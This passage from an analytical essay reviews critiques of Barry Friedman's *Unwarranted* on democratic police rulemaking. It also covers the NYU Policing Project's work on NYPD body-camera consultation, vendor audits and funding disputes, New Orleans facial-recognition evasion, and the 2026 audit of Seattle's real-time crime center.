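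Franks thinks that point comes early in policing, because the country has too little policing as well as too much. Friedman says the public tolerates harsh tactics because it fears crime. She replies that the public also tolerates a good deal of crime when white men commit it, especially against women. In 2018 a white man admitted to abducting a Native woman and strangling her until she passed out. He was sentenced to two years, with one suspended and credit for the time he had spent at home in an ankle monitor. The prosecutor called the deal a "pass." Franks argues that men who benefit from such leniency have little reason to want the system changed.

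Her evidence is mostly about people other than the police. A prosecutor made that deal, and her longest example is the Senate's handling of a sexual assault allegation against then Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh, which he denied. But she has found a real omission in Friedman's rules, which specify what officers may not do to people without a good reason but barely cover what officers must do for someone who reports a rape. Public rules could cover that too, for instance by stating when detectives must investigate a complaint.

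Whether interests converge probably depends on the practice. License plate cameras record white drivers along with everyone else, so Friedman's appeal to self-interest might persuade them. Stop-and-frisk falls mainly on young minority men, so a white voter has good reason not to believe it could happen to him.

### Will officers follow the rules?

Zalman agreed with virtually every point in the book on first reading but worried about how its ideas would be put into practice. He compares it with *Actual Innocence*, a book on wrongful convictions by Barry Scheck, Peter Neufeld and Jim Dwyer that ended with a list of reforms. One was to set up innocence projects at law schools, and a national network of them followed. *Unwarranted* has no comparable plan. Its readers have to hope that lawyers and judges will absorb the argument and start asking police to show authorization, although Zalman accepts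 that the Policing Project partly makes up for this.

He also thinks legal scholars underestimate what economists call the agency problem, which arises when people must rely on others whose work they can't easily watch. A city council can adopt a rule, but commanders have to pass it on to sergeants, and sergeants to officers who may think it foolish. New York's police department already prohibited chokeholds in 2014, when Eric Garner died after an officer used one on him. In Chicago, the political scientist Wesley Skogan found resistance to community policing at every level. Managers feared for their status, sergeants doubted the program would work, and the union defended its work rules. Skogan concluded that the reform needed the mayor to make it a priority.

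Zalman also describes a study of the police departments in Schenectady and Syracuse, New York. For a year and a half, researchers gave commanders monthly survey results on how people felt officers had treated them. Some officers supported the effort. Others resented it, partly because they felt their own bosses didn't treat them as fairly as they were supposed to treat the public. The campaign promoted courtesy and had no binding rules, so it is only indirect evidence of how officers would respond to a law. An experiment in Seattle was more encouraging. Sergeants met with randomly chosen officers to discuss how they had handled routine incidents, and those officers later made fewer arrests and used force less often than a comparison group. If that result holds elsewhere, a city that wants its rules to work should spend money on sergeants as well as on drafting the rules.

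Fragmentation slows reform further. The country has about 18,000 police forces, some 2,000 of them with a single officer, and most reforms require persuading them one at a time. Zalman gives the example of the "third degree," the beating of suspects to get confessions. The Wickersham Commission exposed it in 1931 and police leaders repudiated it at once, but officers were still doing it in 1950. He still ends hopefully, arguing that by the 2010s police leaders could realistically talk about changing street culture, which no sensible chief would have attempted in the 1960s.

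### Ponomarenko against rulemaking

A more damaging challenge came from Ponomarenko, Friedman's co-author on other work. In their 2017 chapter, *Democratic Accountability and Policing*, they wrote that policing was "sorely lacking" in front-end accountability. Ponomarenko (2019) later argued in *Rethinking Police Rulemaking* that notice-and-comment rulemaking is "not a particularly apt solution" to the problems of policing. She was disagreeing with some sixty years of scholarship, including her 2015 article with Friedman, and not with his book in particular, but the book depends on much of the same reasoning.

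Miriam Seifter, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, sets out four problems. One is that police departments have little reason to make rules. An environmental agency writes rules because it needs them to govern other people, whereas the police enforce laws that somebody else wrote. Rules the police made would mostly bind the police themselves, and a public rule on which offenses officers ignore would attract attention they don't want.

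Legislatures could order police departments to make rules, but they would have to specify when a rule is required. This is easy if a department wants to buy a drone. It is much harder for the use of force or the choice of whom to stop, because those practices change gradually and there may be no particular day when anyone adopts a new policy. Legislatures would also have to decide which rules need public comment. Most of the important rules are internal instructions to officers, and federal law typically exempts that kind of rule from public comment.

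The fourth problem, which Seifter finds most fundamental, is that policing might not improve even if departments published draft policies and people commented on them. Policing offers few "referendum moments," simple choices on which a member of the public can usefully vote yes or no, and outsiders often can't tell which rule is causing the trouble. In New Orleans, for example, the Justice Department traced poor police service partly to a lax policy on officers' second jobs. Hardly anyone reading a draft of that policy would have guessed that it affected police service.

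Ponomarenko would instead create what she calls regulatory intermediaries, permanent bodies that represent the public and help regulate the police. In large cities these could be police commissions or inspectors general. An inspector general with access to staffing records and complaints could have found the New Orleans problem. Small towns can't afford one, so she suggests that states do this work, perhaps through a statewide audit bureau. She concedes that states have not been very open to police reform, but local politics hasn't regulated the police well either.

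Her argument mostly doesn't weaken Friedman's case on surveillance, because buying a plate reader is a distinct decision, with a date and a price, that a council can debate before the police use it. He also has a partial answer on incentives, because police would want rules if courts refused to approve searches without them. However, few courts do that, and a judge would have as much trouble as a legislature in telling when a patrol habit becomes a policy. Her objections on stops and force are stronger than any in the symposium, because they apply even when officers and citizens want the process to work.

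It is unclear how well the alternative works. Seifter quotes Ponomarenko's admission that "we know far too little" about what makes such bodies effective and that cities have set them up without a clear theory of what they should achieve. She wants researchers to check whether these bodies produce useful information, give departments a reason to act on it, and involve the people affected.

In *Regulatory intermediaries and the challenge of democratic policing* (2022), Cheng and Qu examined transcripts of the Chicago Police Board's monthly public meetings from September 2009 to February 2021. They found that such a body can end up regulating the public as much as it regulates the police. Tony Cheng also spent two years studying how New York's police dealt with community councils, clergy and activists in two Brooklyn precincts. His book *The Policing Machine* describes a department that used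 these relationships to manage its own legitimacy. Both studies are a problem for Friedman, since a department that can steer its meetings with the public could presumably do the same with a comment period.

### Fair process or less punishment

The law professor Jocelyn Simonson thinks the usual proposals give the public too small a role and treat it too much as a single body. In *Police Reform Through a Power Lens*, she argues for shifting power over the police to the people they have most often harmed. As Trevor Gardner describes her case in his reply, *By Any Means* (2021), people with felony records might sit on oversight boards, and civilian panels might dismiss police commissioners or pass policies that bind the department. These measures would change much more than inviting comments on a draft.

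Simonson's proposal addresses a weakness in Friedman's, which is that the people police stop most have little influence over legislators. She admits that it would not necessarily lead to less policing. She values the shift in power mainly for its own sake, because it reduces one group's domination of another.

Gardner thinks this order is wrong. He sees fairer and less punitive policy as the main purpose of reform, and a fair way of making policy as secondary. The two goals can conflict even within a poor neighborhood. He draws on the sociologist Elijah Anderson, who found that residents of poor and working-class black neighborhoods in one city divided their neighbors into "decent" people and "street" people. The "decent" residents often called the police about the others and grew frustrated when officers did too little. If they controlled the local police, they might well ask for more arrests.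 Gardner adds that people who live with a lot of violence may not want less policing until the violence falls, and that reducing it may take welfare policies no neighborhood can enact.

Gardner's criticism applies to democratic policing in general and is a fair warning to anyone who expects public participation to produce mild policing. But he would choose between neighborhood control and a panel of state experts based on which delivers the reforms he wants. That assumes reformers already know how much policing a neighborhood should have, and residents who called the police about the drug dealing next door might disagree with them.

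## How the Policing Project put the book's ideas into practice

Friedman told NYU Law that he was writing *Unwarranted* when the Snowden leaks made him wonder whether its ideas could be used in "actual practice." He founded the Policing Project in 2015 to get governments, residents and police talking about how the police should work. The book relies on judges to force that conversation, but the Project began with police departments that were willing to have it.

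In an early leaflet, the Policing Project keeps the book's three requirements (advance rules, openness and public input) and adds a fourth, a check that the rules do more good than harm. The book describes how judges rarely ask whether a tactic works, and this check, usually a cost-benefit analysis, fills that gap. According to the leaflet, the few existing studies of police costs looked only at budgets. The Project also wanted to count lost time, dignity and trust, though it admits these are hard to measure.

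Each requirement led to projects at the Policing Project. Staff wrote model policies and worked with California's justice department on a guide to collecting data on police stops. In Tucson and Chicago, they helped set up civilian bodies to advise the police regularly. They also tried to teach civilian review boards, which judge past misconduct, to comment on future rules.

### New York's body cameras

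The Project's largest early test came from a lawsuit over New York's stop-and-frisk program. In 2013 a federal judge ruled in the case and ordered the police to try out body cameras for a year. The department drafted a policy for the cameras and asked the Project to find out what New Yorkers thought of it, a step the court had not required.

The Policing Project's *Report to the NYPD Summarizing Public Feedback* describes how the public consultation worked. From 29 June to 7 August 2016, anyone could read the draft online, answer twelve questions about it in any of eight languages, and add comments. Staff and interns called more than a hundred officials and organizations to publicize the consultation, libraries put up flyers, and radio stations ran announcements. Just over 30,000 people answered, of whom 25,126 said they lived, worked or studied in the city. They left more than 26,000 comments,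 too many to read, so staff read a random sample of 400 for each question.

The respondents were not representative of New York. Sixty percent were white, in a city that is one-third white, and 57 percent were between 18 and 35. Only 47 people completed the questionnaire in Spanish. But the groups mostly agreed. Sixty-one percent of white respondents, 67 percent of Hispanic respondents and 70 percent of black respondents supported recording every interaction with the public. Weighting the answers by race would therefore still leave a clear majority in favor, though it would not correct for respondents having chosen to take part.

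The NYPD (2017) replied the following April in a 28-page document, which also covered a separate survey of 5,419 officers. The outcomes on five of the main questions were as follows.

| Question | What the public respondents wanted | What the department did |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people in public places that the camera is on | 73% wanted this to be compulsory, most of them allowing a delay for safety | Turned a suggestion into an instruction, with exceptions |
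| How long to keep ordinary footage | Most who answered wanted longer than six months | Doubled the period to a year |
| What to record | 64% wanted every interaction recorded | Added some encounters but refused to record everything |
| Whether officers may watch their footage before reporting on a use of force | 68% said no | Let them watch it before giving a compelled statement |
| When to release footage of high-profile incidents | 51% said as soon as possible | Set no deadline |

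The department argued some of its refusals well. It said that recording everything would mean filming people who ask for directions, or who are unconscious and getting CPR, and the New York Civil Liberties Union had also asked it not to record casual encounters. The department did agree to store footage longer, against the advice of privacy groups, and only about 5,000 people had answered the question about storage.

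The department was less convincing about letting officers watch their own footage. It could point to a near-even split in public opinion for ordinary cases, with 46 percent in favor and 49 percent against, but the public clearly opposed the practice in cases involving force. The department argued that officers have little chance to tailor their accounts because, by the time they have to give a statement, investigators already know a great deal and may have film from other cameras. However, its own footnotes list five large cities, including Washington and San Francisco, that don't let officers who have shot someone watch the footage before their first report or interview, so a stricter rule was evidently workable.

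In *Good cop cameras, bad rules*, Harlan Yu concluded that the department wasn't really interested in what the public thought. His objection carries some weight because he runs Upturn, a technology and civil rights group, and by 2020 he was on the Project's advisory board. Friedman and Ponomarenko defended the exercise in *Pulling the Public into Police Accountability*, an op-ed for Gotham Gazette, although they too would have preferred some different rules. They compared the police to an administrative agency, which must listen to comments and give reasons but need not do what the public wants. They wrote that a city council might follow public opinion more closely, but it might also do nothing, or do what the police union wanted.

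The comparison leaves out that agencies take comments seriously because a court may later examine their reasons. New York's police had volunteered to consult, and nobody would review their answers except on the sections about stops and some arrests, which a federal monitor had to approve. The Project's work in Los Angeles went further. In 2017 the city's police released no footage unless a court case required it. The Project gathered public views for the police commission, which could set policy for the department, and helped it write a new policy. According to NYU Law's *Can law enforcement be both tech-driven and just?* (2019), that policy later became a state law requiring every department in the state to release footage of police shootings and deaths from force within 45 days.

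New York's police still take public comments on their body camera policy. The NYPD's *Body Worn Cameras* (2026) records that the department deleted from its draft a statement that the cameras do not use artificial intelligence, after commenters pointed out that the term has no standard definition. The commenters were right, but the final policy gives the public less information than the draft did.

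### A survey and a set of principles

To find out how common such consultations were, the Policing Project worked with the Police Foundation and the National Urban League to survey police departments and community members. Its *Beyond the Conversation* (2018) reports answers from 128 agencies and 239 community members. Nearly all the agencies met with the public in some way, but only 53 percent had asked for views on their policies, and 40 percent had asked before adopting new technology. Just under half said they had changed a policy as a result, and several said they were trying to educate the public about decisions they had already made.

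Seventy-three percent of the community members said they would very likely respond if the police asked them about policy. Their main reason for hesitating was doubt that the police would listen. One wrote, "The police talk to us a lot, but their actions don't change." Yet nearly a third of the agencies thought the public wasn't interested.

Everyone in the survey chose to answer, so its figures don't describe the whole country. Departments that ignore the public were probably less likely to fill in a questionnaire about engagement, which suggests the true rates were lower. The community figure probably errs the other way, because people who answer surveys about policing are unusually willing to give their opinions. Of the agencies that sought views on policies and practices, 69 percent named body cameras, by far the most common subject. Cameras suit a questionnaire better than most police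 work does, which is consistent with Ponomarenko's later doubts about rulemaking.

Friedman also led a slower effort to write the rules themselves. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts model law, began its policing project in 2015 with Friedman as Reporter, or chief drafter, and Ponomarenko as one of the associate reporters. Members approved the finished *Principles of the Law, Policing* in May 2022, and it went on sale in 2025 (American Law Institute, *Policing Principles Now Available*, 2025). The principles are binding only if a legislature or department adopts them. Camden County, New Jersey, based its use-of-force policy largely on the section on force, which members had approved in 2017. Under the policy, officers must avoid unnecessary force and use as little as they can, which is stricter than the constitutional test of what a reasonable officer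 would do. The project's work on force partly answers the complaint that the book neglects the subject.

### Auditing the companies

Only a few large companies specialize in selling technology to the country's 18,000 police departments. The Project's staff realized that if they persuaded one company to change a product, every department that bought it would get the change. In 2018 Friedman joined an ethics board at Axon, which makes body cameras. He worked with the Project's staff on a report that found face recognition too unreliable to use in the cameras, and Axon announced that it would leave the technology out.

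A company can do this faster than 18,000 town councils, but it can also reverse its decision, and the public has no vote either way. The board also had no power over what Axon did next. In June 2022, Friedman and eight other members resigned after the company announced plans for drones armed with Tasers.

The Project also audited surveillance programs for their effects on civil liberties. Baltimore had hired Persistent Surveillance Systems to photograph the city from an airplane, which let police follow people live and after the fact. According to PubliCola's *What Is the NYU Policing Project* (2026), the 2020 audit of the program found a strong potential for civil rights violations and a likelihood of "mission creep," meaning police would find more and more uses for the pictures.

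Friedman later wrote that the audit "played a role" in the federal courts' decision that such surveillance was unconstitutional. In June 2021 the full Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, ruled 8–7 that the program violated the Fourth Amendment. The audit came first, which is consistent with his claim but doesn't show how much the judges relied on it. *Carpenter* had already provided much of the legal argument, since the planes, like phone records, let police reconstruct where people had been. The city had stopped the flights before the ruling.

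The Project also audited Ring, the Amazon company that sells doorbell cameras. Friedman said that groups the Project consulted agreed the work had produced important information and led to changes, but this is his own account of his organization's success. Ring, like Axon, decided for itself whether to make changes.

More recently the Project has gone to court, as the book recommends. Its *Recent Announcements* lists a suit over South Carolina's use of license plate readers and another over an Oregon intelligence center that watched pipeline protesters. Both rest on the claim that the state never authorized the surveillance, and Friedman wants judges to ask about authorization first. An appeals court has revived the Oregon case, and the South Carolina plaintiffs have appealed. The Project has also published reports warning that new DNA technology lacks regulation.

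### The money

In April 2022 a coalition of NYU law students, supported by the activist group Stop LAPD Spying, accused the Policing Project of making surveillance respectable on behalf of the companies that sell it. Zarook (2022) reports in *The NYU Policing Project's Dirty Money Dilemma* that the students found Axon, ShotSpotter and the police software company Mark43 among the Project's partners and funders. The students wanted the Project to refuse money from police agencies and from companies that profit from police violence and surveillance. The chief executives of ShotSpotter and Mark43 were on its advisory board in 2020.

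ShotSpotter sells microphones that detect gunfire and alert the police. The Project's 2019 audit found "relatively limited privacy risks" and recommended that the company store less audio and refuse requests for it. The company began adopting these recommendations. A cost-benefit report in January 2021 said that the system could be expensive but had few social costs. ShotSpotter had given the Project unrestricted funding since 2018, and their existing relationship had helped start the study.

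Later findings made the favorable report look worse. The Associated Press reported that the system could miss gunfire close to a microphone or mistake fireworks for shots. Chicago's inspector general found that alerts rarely led police to evidence of a gun crime. If officers keep rushing to false alarms, mostly in neighborhoods that aren't white, that is also a social cost, which a cost-benefit study should examine.

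Friedman replied in a private email that calling the Project pro-surveillance was "both wrong and hurtful." He pointed to Baltimore, Ring and the Oregon lawsuit, and said some of the corporate money came from philanthropic arms with no connection to police technology. He also said publicly that the Project discloses its funders and that people should judge its research on its merits. Stop LAPD Spying answered that he had not addressed the partnerships with ShotSpotter and Axon.

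In its report on face recognition, the Project advised Axon not to put the technology in its cameras, so its record doesn't support the accusation that it approves whatever its funders sell. But disclosing the funding only warns readers that a study may be biased, and few city councils have the staff to redo a cost-benefit analysis. Friedman complains in the book that police technology escapes independent scrutiny, so the Project had particular reason not to take a vendor's money while studying its product.

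### New Orleans breaks its own rule

New Orleans had the kind of law Friedman calls for in the book. In 2022 its council let police use facial recognition to identify particular suspects in violent crimes, but not to watch the public generally. Officers had to send a picture to trained examiners at a state center, and the department had to report its searches to the council.

In May 2025 the *Washington Post* revealed that police had been getting help from Project NOLA, a private nonprofit. Its camera network scanned the faces of passersby against a watch list and sent alerts to officers' phones when it found a match. Arrests that resulted from the alerts did not appear in the department's reports to the council. The police superintendent had suspended the alerts in April while the department checked whether they complied with the ordinance.

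The council had made a clear rule in public, but the police got around it because somebody else owned the cameras. Zalman's worry that officers won't follow rules they didn't write applies here. Reporting requirements also have a weakness, since a council that learns about searches only from the police won't hear about those the police leave out. The rule still mattered, because it turned what would have been a *Post* story about an unpopular technology into one about a police department evading the law.

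### Seattle's crime center

A real-time crime center collects live video and other police data in one place, where analysts can search it with software. About 300 American communities have one, according to PubliCola. Seattle's council approved its center's software in October 2024, and the center opened in May 2025. The council's approval was already an improvement on the police's secret purchase of drones.

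Barnett (2026) reports in *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center* that police can use the system to watch more than 500 public and private cameras live, and that the owners of about 900 others have agreed to share footage on request. The software, Axon's Fusus, can search video for details such as vehicles, purses and clothing colors. When police tested a search for a person in a gray shirt and gray pants, it returned a pigeon. Seattle bars facial recognition.

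Katie Wilson, who had opposed surveillance in her campaign for mayor, paused the installation of more cameras in March 2026, and the city brought in the Policing Project to audit the center. Seattle's police chief resigned from the Project's advisory board, and the department said he had never met with the board. The Project was also examining a product made by Axon, one of the companies the students had complained about.

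On 9 November 2026 the Project published 19 recommendations. It found that the police lacked formal written policies on basic matters, such as how long to keep data and when officers may use the center. It also found that they were keeping some footage indefinitely. FOX 13 Seattle's *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video* (2026) adds that the police were not logging some AI searches. Without a log, nobody can check afterward whom an officer looked for or why.

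The most contentious recommendation was that police should need a warrant to trace someone's movements through old footage, except in an emergency. This is the book's rule for looking up one person in bulk data. The audit also covers the harder case of a detective who has a crime scene but no suspect. Max Isaacs, the Project's director of technology law and policy, said police could still check the cameras at the scene to see who had been there, but would need a warrant once they began following someone through the rest of the city's cameras.

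The audit took no position on whether Seattle should have the center, and it called the evidence that such surveillance prevents or solves crime "thin." The Seattle Police Department (2026) reports that the chief credited the center with helping detectives make arrests in 53 percent of the previous year's homicide cases. That figure doesn't show how many of those cases detectives would have solved without the center.

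The day after the audit came out, Wilson approved the expansion. Sundberg (2026), in *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle*, reports that the new cameras will go up in the Capitol Hill nightlife district and around a high school in the Central District, and that civil rights groups accused the mayor of betraying her campaign promises. The audit had not covered cybersecurity or license plate readers, which the city had suspended because of a new state law. According to KIRO 7's *Mayor Wilson moves forward with turning on Seattle police cameras* (2026), the city will spend the next several months working through the recommendations, including those on how long to keep video and who may see it. Wilson therefore approved the cameras before these rules were ready. The Project's chief of staff, Katie Kinsey, had said that the city should adopt the recommendations if the center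 was to keep running.

Even the rules Seattle already had did not fully control the system. *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities* (Sundberg, 2026) describes two other reports, which found that the center was streaming city traffic cameras without authorization and that federal agencies had access to traffic camera data. One of them, by the city's inspector general, said that police and city leaders "did not sufficiently consider" private cameras when they developed and approved the system (quoted in Through the Static, *OIG analysis of Seattle's surveillance systems finds gaps in guardrails*, 2026). The council approved the system based on an incomplete description of it.

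Elsewhere in Washington State, outside agencies gained access to police data without a vote and, in some cases, without the department's agreement. Axios' *Washington police data gaps let the feds in, report finds* (2025) covers a University of Washington study of license plate readers made by Flock Safety. The study found that some departments had shared their data directly with the US Border Patrol, while ten others had given no formal authorization but had data that was accessible through technical "back doors." A town can write a good rule on sharing data and still break it unknowingly if nobody checks how the vendor has set up the software. Inspectors found Seattle's unauthorized cameras and university researchers found the back doors, so the front-end rules depended on the kind of after-the-fact review that Friedman thinks gets too much attention.
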